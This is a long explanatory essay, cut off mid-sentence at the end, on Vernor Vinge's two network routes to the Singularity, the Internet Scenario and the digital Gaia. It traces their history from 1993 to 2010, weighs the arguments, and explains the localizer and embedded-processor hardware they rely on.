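# The Internet waking up and the digital Gaia: two of Vernor Vinge's singularity scenarios and what happened instead

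## What are the two scenarios, and when did Vinge propose them?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American science-fiction novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. Outside fiction, people know him mostly for popularising the technological Singularity, the idea that technology will soon create greater-than-human intelligence and that nobody can usefully predict what follows. Discussion of the Singularity usually centres on one very capable computer program that researchers build on purpose. Vinge also considered other routes, including two in which the superhuman intelligence is a network. In the Internet Scenario, humanity and its networks, computers and databases together work well enough to count as a superhuman being. In the digital Gaia scenario, the superhuman being is the network of small processors inside cars, thermostats and other ordinary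 objects.

The Internet Scenario dates to a 1993 paper by Vinge, in which the digital Gaia is only an aside. He listed the digital Gaia as a separate path in 2005 and defined it under its own name in 2008.

### What Vinge meant by the Singularity

According to *The Singularity*, a special report of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), Vinge first used the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence on a conference panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his first "in-print fling" at the subject (*Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*). He made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored in March 1993. He described a point past which people would have to discard their existing models of the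 world.

In reply to commentaries that the economist Robin Hanson had collected, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. The first was that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence. The second was that progress after that will take forms that are harder to understand than any earlier advance, which is why the word "singularity" fits. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity fails, as happens to the curve of 1/x at zero. In physics, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. Vinge (2005) used both senses in notes for a talk that September, and added that nothing has to become infinite.

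Prediction would fail at that point partly because of a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Vinge compared this step with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can work through a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could do this much faster than people would be about as far ahead of them as they are of animals.

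John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, had already talked of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches. So in both network scenarios, a very large Internet or a chip in every lamp would count as a Singularity only if the system as a whole could outthink people.

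### The four routes of 1993

The 1993 paper has a list of four ways in which science might get there:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhumanly intelligent entity;
- connections between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the human intellect.

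All of these except the biological route depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. Vinge based his timing on that trend and expected the event within thirty years. He noted a friendly complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for the previous thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

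Vinge grouped the networks and the human-computer connections under intelligence amplification, which means making people and their tools more capable together instead of building a separate mind. He thought this was probably easier than pure AI. Of the amplification projects he listed, he judged that using the Internet as a combined human and machine tool was progressing fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else.

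### The hardware, for readers new to it

A processor is a chip that carries out a program's instructions, such as adding, comparing or moving numbers. A laptop's processor runs whatever program its owner starts, while an embedded processor controls the object it is built into, such as a car's brakes or a rice cooker. Embedded processors have long outnumbered computers. *Embrace the Swarm*, from the late 1990s, gives figures of 200 million computers in the world and 6 billion cheap chips in other objects, or thirty chips for every computer.

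A sensor turns something physical into a signal that a processor can use. Amato (2000), in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?*, gave cameras, microphones and strain gauges as examples and took their spread as a sign that the planet was becoming self-aware, so Vinge was not the only one to have the idea behind the digital Gaia. An effector is a motor, valve or switch through which a computer changes something physical. In a thermostat, the sensor measures the room's temperature, the processor compares the reading with the setting, and the effector is a switch that turns on the boiler.

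When the thermostat is connected to a network, it becomes a node, a device that sends, receives or forwards messages. In some of Vinge's stories the nodes are "localizers", networked processors that can determine their own position. Finney (2002), in *Early work towards Vingean localizers*, described them as self-powered devices with limited sensing that connect to any others nearby, then send their data to a computer for people to read.

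A computer sending a message over the Internet cuts it into small pieces, called packets, and labels each with its destination address. Nodes called routers read the address and pass the packet on, and the receiving computer puts the pieces back in order. A router doesn't need to interpret the message to do this.

The Internet is a system of linked networks, along with the rules for moving packets across it. The web, a collection of linked pages, is one of the things that run on it. Email and the readings of a connected thermostat also cross the Internet, but they are not web pages. Kelly (2005), in *We Are the Web*, traces the idea of linked pages to the engineer Vannevar Bush in 1945, well before the Internet existed. Vinge did not have the web particularly in mind in 1993. His example of a "group mind" was Usenet, a system of discussion groups where the people who ran computers helped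 one another fix them.

### From an aside to a named scenario

Embedded processors play a small part in the 1993 paper. Vinge thought the Singularity would probably come unexpectedly, perhaps after researchers had adjusted a few parameters in a model whose predecessors had done nothing interesting. If networking by then reached into "ubiquitous embedded systems", it might seem as if our artifacts as a whole had "suddenly wakened". On the plainest reading, the intelligence starts in the researchers' model, and everyone else notices it in the embedded systems. None of the four routes he lists involves the processors in objects waking by themselves.

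By 2005, Vinge treated the Internet and networks of small devices as separate routes to the singularity. In notes for an April talk to USENIX, an association of computer-systems specialists, Vinge (2005) asked what would happen if the Internet attained life and intelligence, and separately what would happen if "fine-grained distributed systems" were aggressively successful. A fine-grained distributed system spreads its work over very many small machines instead of a few large ones. Here the machines were embedded processors that communicate, and he summarized the outcome as "The physical world awakes". He also used this case to illustrate a slow transition, one that takes years and leaves time to plan, which fits poorly with the sudden awakening he described in 1993. His September list also kept the two routes separate. A year later, in a talk transcribed in *vernor vinge on out cyberworld*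 (2006), he traced the hardware for a world full of small computers back to the embedded systems of the 1980s.

Vinge was using the name "digital Gaia" by June 2008, when *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008) appeared in a special issue of *IEEE Spectrum*. *Signs of the singularity* sets out five scenarios. Four match the routes he described in 1993, and the digital Gaia is new. Gaia is the Greek goddess of the earth, and the chemist James Lovelock had used her name for his hypothesis that living things and their surroundings together regulate conditions on the planet.

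Vinge may have used the name in print earlier, possibly in an essay in *Wired* magazine of January 2000, but this is unconfirmed. His own list of his nonfiction includes no *Wired* essay, but this is weak evidence against one because the list also omits the 2008 *Spectrum* essay. It is safe to say that the idea was a separate path by April 2005 and had its name by June 2008.

In notes from July 2010 for a talk at a conference on applications of AI, Vinge (2010) called the digital Gaia a "clearcut, credible path" to the Singularity. He joked that if it resembled a religion, it was animism rather than an apocalyptic religion. He also kept his window of 2005 to 2030, which is still open.

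Neither network scenario was Vinge's main forecast in these later years. In a 2007 talk, which Brand summarised in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Vinge expected AIs to drive the change once they could educate themselves. Even in the 2008 essay, when he pictured a Singularity that takes only hours, he had in mind a research group whose experiment finally succeeds. He took both network scenarios seriously as possibilities, and he expected the Singularity to come from some combination of the five scenarios.

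### The two definitions side by side

Vinge's 2008 descriptions of the two scenarios, as reproduced in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, are almost identical. In both, something becomes "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being", but the scenarios differ in what that something is.

| | Internet Scenario | Digital Gaia |
|---|---|---|
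| What becomes the superhuman being? | Humanity together with its networks, computers and databases | The network of embedded microprocessors |
| Are people part of the entity? | Yes | No |
| How does it act on physical objects? | Largely through people | Directly, through effectors |

In the Internet Scenario, human judgement is part of the being that Vinge defined, so the machines and stored data alone would not qualify. The digital Gaia, by contrast, could keep running while everyone slept. The distinction is a little blurred, because in 2010 Vinge imagined networked sensors, effectors and logic in our bodies as well as in our artifacts. A pacemaker might then be part of the digital Gaia, though the patient's thoughts would not.

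Effectors also come from the 2010 notes and are not mentioned in the 2008 definition. But embedded processors are built to run objects, so a network of them would already control brakes, valves and locks. The being in the Internet Scenario would instead rely on people for most of its physical work, as humanity does now.

In his essay for the special report by Zorpette and Horgan, Vinge thought a pure Internet Scenario would leave the most room for argument about whether it had happened, since there might be no distinct superhuman player to point to. He thought the digital Gaia would be harder to deny, because the everyday world would become palpably strange.

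### Three meanings of "waking up"

Vinge wrote that a network might "wake up", a phrase that can refer to intelligence, agency or consciousness. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, ideally of many kinds. Agency is the pursuit of goals through action. Consciousness is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system.

A system can have one of these without the others. A chess program that analyses whatever position a player enters may beat every human being, but it starts nothing on its own. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has limited agency and very little intelligence. A dreamer is conscious and does almost nothing. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi used the example of dreaming in the same 2008 special report, where they argued that consciousness does not require sensing the world, acting in it, memory, language, self-reflection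 or emotion. Their evidence is mostly separate human cases, such as patients who lose language or emotion and remain conscious. These cases give reason to doubt that any single item on the list is necessary, but they are weaker support for the claim that a system could lack all of them at once and still be conscious. If Koch and Tononi are right, however, a network could be conscious without doing anything an observer would notice.

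Vinge's test for whether a network had woken up was intelligence. In his 1993 list, waking up meant becoming a superhumanly intelligent entity. In 2008 he required the whole to be "sufficiently effective", which is a matter of performance. He acknowledged at the end of the 2008 essay that people have never agreed on what consciousness or self-awareness is. Research might remove these mysteries and leave only devices smarter than we are, he wrote, and that would still be the Singularity. Evidence about whether the Internet feels anything would therefore not settle whether the Internet Scenario had happened.

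Agency is less clear. Vinge wrote of a "being", and beings usually have goals, but he gave no test for whether a network has them. This matters most for the digital Gaia, because a network with effectors moves physical objects whether or not it has goals. If a software fault closed every water valve in a city, it would look much like a deliberate act to the people living there.

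## How was a computer network with its users supposed to become superhuman?

In the Internet Scenario, Vinge expected a mind to grow, unplanned, out of work that people were already doing on networks, databases and screens for other reasons. He argued in 1993 that people in some sense go beyond natural intelligence whenever they get better at finding information and passing it on. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He expected this route to be easier than pure AI because evolution had already produced human beings, which was the hardest part.

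Vinge also offered a precedent, which he called conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. In the same way, a new kind of intelligence might begin as an aid to the old kind.

To amplify a group rather than one person, Vinge turned to groupware, software that helps a team work together over a local network. He wanted its designers to treat the team as a "combination organism" and to invent rules of order for it. The software would keep the group focused on the problem, give everyone the same databases and separate each member's expertise from their ego. The Internet was the worldwide version of this project.

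### Usenet as the working example

Vinge's one example of a group that already worked this way was Usenet. Suppose a mail program keeps crashing and its administrator cannot see why. She describes the problem in a message, which passes from computer to computer until thousands of other administrators can read it. One of them had the same problem last month and posts the fix. Anyone who keeps a copy can use it the next time the problem occurs.

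Vinge believed that without this "group mind" the computer systems of the day would break down under their own complexity. He gave no measurements, so this is an informed impression. It is plausible because there were more possible faults than any one administrator could learn, and Usenet let administrators draw on what others remembered.

Most of what the group does here is search, using the network to quickly find somebody who already knows the answer. This makes every administrator more capable, but it doesn't require an idea that no single person could have. The search can also fail. Vinge could not remember where I. J. Good had published a rule about treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Using the net, he found pointers to several related works but not the source, and his bibliography has a plea for help where the citation should be.

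### The argument in steps

Vinge never laid out his argument formally. It can take this form:

1. People who exchange information well can together solve problems that none of them could solve alone.
2. Such a group becomes more capable as its members get better access to information and to one another.
3. Connectivity, bandwidth, archive size and computer speed are all increasing.
4. *Unstated:* the group's gains do not level off before it is far more capable than any person.
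5. *Unstated:* fast enough exchange turns many people into one agent, instead of many well-informed people.
6. Therefore the network and its users may become a superhumanly intelligent entity.

The four quantities in the third premise each help in a different way. Connectivity is how many people and machines can reach one another, and as it grows, someone who knows the answer is more likely to see the question. Bandwidth is how much data a link can carry each second, and with enough of it an administrator can send the whole faulty program instead of a description. A larger archive keeps more old answers, and faster computers can search it. All four have grown enormously since 1993, so the third premise has held up well.

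The fourth premise is shakier. In 1993 Vinge did consider that hardware might stop improving, but that is a different worry from hardware improving while the benefits shrink. He came closer to this second worry later. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, suggested that the Singularity might fail to happen because the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If E is the first and H the second, then

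E = k log H

where k is a constant. Every doubling of H then adds the same fixed amount to E. Going from one unit of hardware to a thousand brings the same gain as going from a thousand to a million. Hardware that doubled every two years would give software that improved by equal small steps.

Vinge offered this as a possibility and applied it to software, but groups could follow a similar curve. The first expert to read a question may add a great deal, while the ten-thousandth will mostly know things that others have already posted.

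The 1993 paper's closest thing to support for the fifth premise is a comparison with biology. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued that mutualism, in which organisms benefit one another, is the great driving force in evolution. Vinge took the picture of the biosphere as a data processor from *Microcosmos*, her 1986 book with Dorion Sagan. Bacteria, for example, can pass genes to quite different kinds of bacteria, so a defence against a poison may evolve in one kind and then turn up in many others. Together they try out huge numbers of solutions and keep the ones that work.

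Vinge thought the Internet was repeating this process a million times faster, with "millions of humanly intelligent agents (ourselves)" as its parts. He gave no calculation for the speed. He also saw the anarchy of the network's growth as evidence of its potential, which fits the comparison because nobody manages the biosphere either.

The comparison supports the first two premises well, because it shows that unplanned exchange can produce solutions. It supports the fifth much less, because biologists can explain how drug resistance spreads without supposing that all bacteria form one agent. People are far cleverer than bacteria, but each person also has their own plans.

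### Who does the thinking?

The Internet Scenario could mean that people do the thinking while machines store, carry and sort what they produce, or that the machines wake up by themselves, without help from their users. Vinge's 1993 wording favours the first reading. His list has large computer networks "(and their associated users)" waking up, and he would have had no reason to mention the users if the machines were enough.

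Vinge revised the paper that winter for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, under the title *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He removed the brackets around the users, which could have made them look like an afterthought, so that networks and users wake up on equal terms. He also cut the Usenet example and the remark about reaching the Singularity before anything else. Both versions class the Internet as intelligence amplification. The original even mentions an Internet that wakes up "along with all mankind", a prospect he admitted people could see as a nightmare.

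Vinge's later descriptions mostly include the users too. In *2020 Computing*, Vinge (2006) called the Internet a "creativity machine" and defined it as a few hundred million computers, the system that connects them and some millions of people using both. In a 2012 talk he described "group minds", ordinary people who use technology to solve problems together at a new speed and scale. According to *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds*, an account by the talk's host, he thought this route was probably more benign than building an AI. The main exception is the 2005 talk, where he asked what would happen if the Internet "itself" attained life and intelligence, but the first work he listed under that question was a book in which people are part of the organism.

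By 2010 the balance between people and machines had begun to interest Vinge, and perhaps to bother him. He pointed out that however good the networks are, they can draw on only a few billion people, while the machines have much more room to grow. If only the machines can keep growing, their share of the work will grow too, and the first reading will slowly turn into the second. He still hoped that on this route something like humanity would guide further progress. His own precedent from 1993 is not encouraging, because the crystals in Cairns-Smith's story, which correspond to people, dropped out.

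### Stock's Metaman

The book on Vinge's 2005 list was Gregory Stock's *Metaman*. It came out in September 1993, six months after Vinge presented his paper, so it was not a source for the original argument. Stock set out the same idea more fully. He claimed that humanity and its creations already form a superorganism, a community of organisms so closely tied together that it is a single living being.

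*The Global Superorganism* (2007) traces the comparison of society to an organism back at least to Aristotle. Stock's version includes machines. He reasoned that a shell, though not alive, is part of an animal because the animal's cells deposited it, and that machines are part of Metaman in the same way. Science, government and business together serve as its brain, using human thought and computer calculation to sense what is going on, interpret it and respond.

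Stock was also more specific than Vinge about what would complete the process. Once the world's store of information was largely electronic, and as easy to manipulate as the patterns in a brain, Metaman would "truly have a 'mind' of its own". If it then became better at sensing itself, it might develop a kind of planetary consciousness. Much of the world's information is now electronic, but Stock expected a mind to follow mainly because of the likeness to a brain.

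The roboticist Hans Moravec reviewed the book in *Mankind Unified, Transcended* and found it convincing, having reached most of the same conclusions himself. But he objected that a single organism has no backup if it fails, and he took global depressions, speculative bubbles and utility breakdowns as signs that Metaman might have internal dynamics that nobody fully understood. He also thought that Stock greatly overrated the long-term importance of human beings, whom automation was already displacing from productive work. Vinge made a similar point about headroom seventeen years later.

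Stock's main argument for treating civilization as one being is that its parts depend on each other. People in a modern city would starve without farmers they never see, much as a liver dies without a heart. But people can depend on each other completely and still want different things, as when a shop and its only supplier haggle over prices.

### Reading speed and attention

If people do the thinking, everything the network carries has to pass through somebody's eyes or ears. An adult reads roughly 250 words a minute, or about 200 bits a second at six characters to a word and eight bits to a character. Faster cables have barely changed that rate. In the 1993 paper, Vinge guessed that a direct connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, five thousand times the reading rate.

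As a group grows, its members soon run out of time to read each other's messages. If each member writes 100 words a day and reads everything the others write, the daily reading takes 40 minutes in a group of 100, almost seven hours in a group of 1,000, and about 67 hours in a group of 10,000. Large groups can therefore work only if most members never see most messages. Someone or something has to choose what each person reads, and for millions of users that will largely be software.

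This arithmetic does not rule out a group mind, since brains are selective too. According to the special report by Zorpette and Horgan, a neuron has links to at most about 100,000 of the brain's 100 billion others. But the arithmetic does undermine the idea that more connectivity and bandwidth will keep making the group more capable, because past a certain size the gains depend on how good the sorting is.

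### Conflicting goals

Usenet's administrators were an easy case. They all wanted their computers to keep running, they could test a suggested cure by trying it, and sharing one took almost no effort. Vinge knew this was not typical. He intended his groupware proposal for teams and warned that in politics the same software would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

In notes for another talk, Vinge (2010) described a race between "Makers" and "Breakers", in which the Breakers have an advantage because destroying things is easier than making them. He wrote that ten years earlier he would have expected vandals to cripple something like Wikipedia, the volunteer-written online encyclopedia. Its success so far had impressed him, though he thought abuse could still do it terrible damage. Wikipedia is probably better evidence for the Internet Scenario than Usenet, since huge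 numbers of strangers produce a single work together. They can do this partly because they have accepted a narrow task.

He also worried that a large country might form its own nationalistic group, cut off from everyone else by barriers in the network. Premises one to four could then all hold, and the result would be several rival superhuman entities. The 1993 magazine version already allows for this, perhaps by accident, because it uses the plural "entities".

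### Nothing decides for the whole

Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of *Wired*, expected a global mind to emerge from networks but thought people would search in vain for its central "I". In *Out of Control* (1994), he wrote that it would have "no headquarters; no head" (quoted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database). The traditional comparison between society and an organism treats the government as the brain, but the world has nearly two hundred governments, and they often disagree.

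The lack of a central controller doesn't in itself rule out a superhuman network, because a brain has no chief neuron either. But a brain controls only one body, so if some neurons favour turning left and others favour turning right, the person still goes one way. The Internet's users can go different ways, and they usually do. They can all read the same evidence about a shared danger and then each do what suits them. Stock himself found individual choices so short-sighted that he wondered whether people could set aside self-interest long enough to deal with global problems.

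In 2010 Vinge imagined "analyst pools", groups of specialists who would advise, say, the managers of a nuclear power plant in real time. They would need rules of order for analysts who disagree, a quick way to swap specialists in and out, and a way to share scarce specialists among all the teams that want them. His novel *Rainbows End* had already featured such methods, but Vinge admitted that it introduced them "with vague handwaving". So seventeen years after he first called for rules of order, he still had no detailed method for making a crowd act as one.

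### Firms, markets and strong superhumanity

Groups of people already outperform individuals without one mind deciding everything. An aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner although nobody in the company could design every part of it. Its chief executive makes some large decisions but never hears about most of the small ones. A market has no chief executive. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price goes up and people drink less coffee, including people who have never heard about the frost. Vinge accepted something like this for humanity as a whole, which he called "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom" in 2005.

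The reply works against the view that superhuman performance needs a single decider, but it makes the Internet Scenario too easy to satisfy. Vinge must have meant more than being more capable than any individual. Markets and large trading companies met that standard centuries before computers, so by that measure the Singularity would already have happened, and there would have been no point in predicting it for 2005 to 2030.

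Vinge's 1993 paper distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind like ours that runs much faster. *Strong superhumanity* is a better kind of mind. He explained the difference with the example of a dog. If a dog's mind were sped up until it had lived for a thousand years, it would probably still not have a single human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to life after the Singularity.

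Vinge found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but he thought a central feature would be the ability to communicate at variable bandwidths, some of them far higher than speech or writing allows. Pieces of a self could then copy themselves and merge, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He suggested that bandwidth might one day be the way to tell oneself from others. By that rule, the Internet's users are still separate selves, because a reader takes in only 200 bits a second from another person, far less than passes between the parts of one brain. This is the most direct reason to doubt the fifth premise.

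A firm is much closer to weak superhumanity. A thousand engineers can do in a year what would take one engineer many lifetimes, but each idea still has to fit in one person's mind and be passed on in words, drawings or numbers. Vinge's comparison with a sped-up dog's mind is a little unfair to people, who write things down and build on them. Today's mathematicians have much the same brains as people had a thousand years ago, yet they prove theorems that would have baffled everyone then. Still, a good student can learn those theorems, and a dog couldn't with any amount of teaching. Vinge allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. The Internet changes how people are connected, but any rewiring of their brains still comes from ordinary learning.

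The choice of standard also explains why Vinge found this scenario the easiest to deny. He was answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that the Singularity might happen without our noticing. If "superhuman" only means more effective than any person, one observer can say that Wikipedia already qualifies while another sees people with better tools, and neither can prove the other wrong. Strong superhumanity leaves less room for dispute, because a network that relies on people to do its thinking does not meet that standard as long as they can exchange thoughts only as fast as they can talk and read.

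## How were embedded processors supposed to become superhuman?

The digital Gaia's messages pass between machines, so human reading speed does not limit it. Vinge described in some detail how ordinary objects would come to sense, find and move things, but said far less about how they would come to think.

### Three stages of hardware

In notes for a 2010 talk on technology and populism, Vinge traced the hardware through three stages:

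1. Embedded systems, in which each processor runs its own object and nothing else.
2. Networked embedded systems, in which the processors exchange messages.
3. "Fine-grained distribution", in which the things around us mostly "know" what and where they are and could, in principle, all exchange messages with one another. A thing that has effectors can also change what is around it.

An object "knows" what and where it is only in the sense that its chip stores a description of it and can calculate its position.

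At the embedded stage, a chip in a radiator valve opens the valve when the room is cold. Once the valve is on a network, it can also signal the boiler to shut down when every room is warm enough. With fine-grained distribution, the windows and curtains are nodes too, so a program can detect that heat is escaping, locate the open window and start the motor that closes it.

A digital Gaia could emerge without anyone wanting one. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05*, called programmable embedded chips an economic miracle that could make most traditional goods "as cheap as dirt". A manufacturer who replaces gears with a chip saves money straight away, whether or not the chips later form a digital Gaia. In 1993, Vinge had argued that every advance in automation brings such an advantage that banning one only ensures somebody else gets it first. By July 2010, Vinge counted hundreds of thousands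 of serious researchers working on one of the paths to the Singularity, many of them without knowing it.

Vinge expected the main hardware problems of the last stage to resemble problems in biology. Busy nodes would need power, and somebody would have to clear away dead nodes, which he called "node guano".

### How a localizer finds its position

A localizer measures distance with a radio pulse and a clock. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a pulse takes about 33 nanoseconds to reach a neighbour 10 metres away. To measure that distance to within one centimetre, it has to time the pulse to within about a thirtieth of a nanosecond.

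If one node recorded when the pulse left and another recorded when it arrived, their clocks would have to agree to within those 33 picoseconds. Timing a round trip avoids this. The node sends a pulse, the neighbour replies after a known delay, and the node subtracts the delay from the total time and halves the result. But if the neighbour takes 300 microseconds to reply and its clock is off by one part in a million, the measured round-trip time is off by 300 picoseconds and the distance by 4.5 centimetres. Practical systems exchange extra messages to cancel most of this error.

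The distances then have to be converted into positions. On a flat floor, the distance to one neighbour places a node somewhere on a circle around that neighbour. The distance to a second usually narrows this to two points, and the distance to a third determines which is right. *Mike Villas's World* (Goldstein, 2004) described how this works in a large network. Each node exchanges pulses with only a dozen or so others, 10 to 20 metres away at most, and passes on the information it has about its other neighbours. Every node in the cluster ends up with its position relative to all the rest. Somebody still has to supply the true coordinates of a few nodes to place the cluster on a map.

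Vinge took his fictional localizers from a real project by Robert Fleming and Cherie Kushner, who founded Æther Wire & Location, a small company that worked under US defence contracts. The company's *GPS++* states the long-term goal as coin-sized devices accurate to a centimetre over kilometres, working among millions of others and running for up to a year on a watch battery. By 2004, Goldstein reported, the device was the size of a pager and could give locations to within a centimetre. It used ultra-wideband radio, which sends very short, weak pulses over a broad range of frequencies. Short pulses help because their arrival times are easier to measure precisely.

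Ultra-wideband is now a commercial technology. Qorvo says its DW3210 chip, which can work with Apple's ultra-wideband chips, is accurate to within 10 centimetres. For its QM35825, it claims 5 centimetres, and says the chip can also find the direction of the other device to within 2 degrees. Walls and people in the way tend to reduce this accuracy.

| Device | Precision in distance | Time a pulse takes to cover it |
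|---|---|---|
| Localizers in Vinge's fiction | A fraction of a millimetre (say 0.5 mm) | 1.7 picoseconds |
| Pager-sized localizer, 2004 | 1 cm | 33 picoseconds |
| QM35825 chip | 5 cm | 167 picoseconds |
| DW3210 chip | 10 cm | 333 picoseconds |

Location accuracy of five centimetres is good enough to find a box on a shelf. Keeping computer graphics fixed to moving players, as in the amusement park in Vinge's fiction, requires accuracy about a hundred times finer.

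Position also mattered to Vinge because nodes that had each other's exact positions could communicate by aimed laser, which would carry far more data than radio. In his story *Synthetic Serendipity*, a boy climbs a tree to replace a node. Once the new node and its neighbours have computed their positions, the laser links start working and labels appear along a property line.

### Reality as its own database

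In his USENIX talk, Vinge proposed a principle for organising very large data systems: "Reality should be its own database." An ordinary database describes things kept elsewhere. A warehouse's inventory might list a pump seal on shelf 3 of aisle 12. If someone moves the seal to aisle 40 without recording it, the inventory stays wrong until someone looks for the seal.

Suppose instead that the warehouse has no inventory list and every box has a localizer. A mechanic's wearable computer sends out a request for a pump seal of a certain size. The nearest boxes relay the request to their neighbours, which pass it on across the building until it reaches a box whose stored description matches. That box sends back its position, and a motorised cart fetches it. When the cart puts the box down in the workshop, the localizer times pulses to its new neighbours to calculate its new position. Each box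 keeps track of its own position, so nobody has to maintain a separate record.

This has a drawback that Vinge did not discuss. In the simplest version every box relays every request, so one search in a warehouse of 100,000 boxes takes about 100,000 radio messages, while searching an inventory on a central computer takes one query. At a thousand searches an hour, the boxes would send a hundred million messages an hour, mostly on battery power. Engineers would soon start storing recent answers on a few mains-powered machines, which would recreate something very like a central inventory.

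Vinge was more interested in what people could do once operations on data became operations on things, which he called cyberspace leaking into the real world. His rule for inventors was to look for the physical version of a search, a copy or an undo. Twentieth-century programmers had often done the reverse, borrowing metaphors such as files and folders from physical life. Vinge expected software to determine most physical outcomes, including bad ones. His 2010 notes include, without comment, a Unix command that forcibly ends all of one user's programs. In a house full of networked devices, the equivalent might disable that person's heating, car and front door.

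### What the name takes from Gaia

Lovelock developed the Gaia hypothesis with Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) describes Gaia as a self-regulating system of living and non-living parts that maintains life. Lovelock later illustrated the idea with an imaginary planet of black and white daisies. White daisies reflect sunlight and cool the planet, and black ones absorb it and warm the planet. If the sun gets hotter, the white daisies do better and spread, which brings the temperature back down without any planning.

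Vinge's name for his scenario, the digital Gaia, borrows this idea of regulation without a planner. Networked thermostats could do something similar. If every electric heater in a city cut back slightly whenever the mains frequency dropped, a sign of overload, together they would steady the power supply without any heater needing information about the city.

The digital Gaia was also supposed to have an intellect, and the original Gaia hypothesis offers no precedent for that. The hypothesis describes regulation, which keeps some quantity near a certain level. Thinking includes working out what would happen in circumstances that have never arisen, the ability Vinge thought set people apart from other animals. Daisies might cool a planet without being able to predict the arrival of a comet. So the hypothesis, which is itself controversial, would support only part of Vinge's scenario even if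 it were entirely correct.

Other people had taken the comparison with Gaia much further than Vinge, who required only that the network be effective enough to count as superhuman. According to *The myth of the Digital Earth between fragmentation and wholeness* (2014), Gaia became mixed up with quasi-religious stories about the Internet, in which digital media are the planet's nervous system and the Earth becomes an omniscient consciousness.

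Lovelock eventually gave machine minds a place in Gaia. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, he imagined newly built cyborgs that would come alive in about an hour, whereas a child needs months to make sense of its surroundings and years to become able to change them. These cyborgs are separate thinkers within the planetary system, while in Vinge's scenario the system itself thinks.

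### Alien minds and animism

Vinge describes the outcome most vividly in his essay for the 2008 special report, quoted here from an edited reprint. In the digital Gaia scenario, "reality itself would wake up", and the result would be beyond human intelligence but "nothing like human". He took this scenario as a hint of how alien the possibilities are.

Vinge did not explain why a digital Gaia would be so alien, but reasons are easy to find. It would take readings from billions of places at once and could lose a million nodes without much harm, whereas a person has one body and sees the world from one place at a time. It would also have had no parents or childhood, and would have no companions of its own kind.

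Vinge had long compared the Singularity to the rise of humankind, which brought one new kind of mind. By 2010, he thought the Cambrian explosion might be a closer precedent. About half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex life forms appeared in a geologically short time. He wondered whether all the possible varieties of mind would get a chance to emerge this time, or whether the first to arrive would block the others.

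Vinge's joke about animism, in the same notes, was a reply to journalists and friends who kept asking whether the Singularity was just a religious apocalypse for technical people, a "Rapture of the Nerds". Animism is the belief that spirits inhabit rivers, trees, stones and other things. In an animist world, ordinary life doesn't end as it would in an apocalypse, but people have to get along with the spirits in the things around them. The designer Brenda Laurel separately explored the connection between animism and pervasive computing in *Designed animism*.

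The analogy with animism fits the hardware better than it fits Vinge's definition. Animists usually deal with many local spirits, each with its own tree or river, while Vinge's definition requires one superhuman being.

### The missing step

Nautilus' *The Forest Spirits of Today Are Computers* compares embedded computing with panpsychism, the view that everything has some sort of mind. The article concludes that engineers have achieved the "pan" by putting computers everywhere but are still working on the "psychic". Vinge's account has the same gap. Sensors take readings, localizers calculate positions, the network carries requests and effectors move things, but he named no process that would turn any of this into understanding or planning.

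In the warehouse, the boxes can respond to a request for a pump seal, but the mechanic has to decide that the pump is worth repairing. Adding boxes would extend the search, but a person would still have to start it. Real sensor networks had the same division of labour. Finney described an experiment in which a drone dropped 30 small sensor nodes along a desert road. The nodes linked up, tracked passing vehicles and later sent their data to the drone when it flew over, leaving people to decide what the traffic meant.

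Vinge seems to have been aware of the difference. In his 2006 talk he said that once millions of objects could identify and locate themselves, the real world would have awakened, but only in the sense that people call a phone smart, without human intelligence. He then suggested that the large groups of creative people connected by that world might become superhuman. That is much closer to the Internet Scenario, with embedded processors as better equipment for those people.

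Vinge may also have expected the intelligence to come from AI research. He described the paths to the Singularity as concurrent and interacting, so one path could supply the mind and another the means to sense and act on the world. This reading fits the 1993 passage in which researchers' software succeeds and the world's artifacts then seem to wake. But it would make the digital Gaia a body for an AI rather than a separate route to superhuman intelligence.

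His USENIX talk has the best candidates for a mechanism. Vinge thought hardware was becoming fast enough for methods of problem solving modelled on biology, such as neural networks. He suggested that programming might become an exercise in evolution, embryology, training or sociology. He gave each of these a single line and did not tie them to embedded processors, but it is possible to imagine how they would apply to heating a city:

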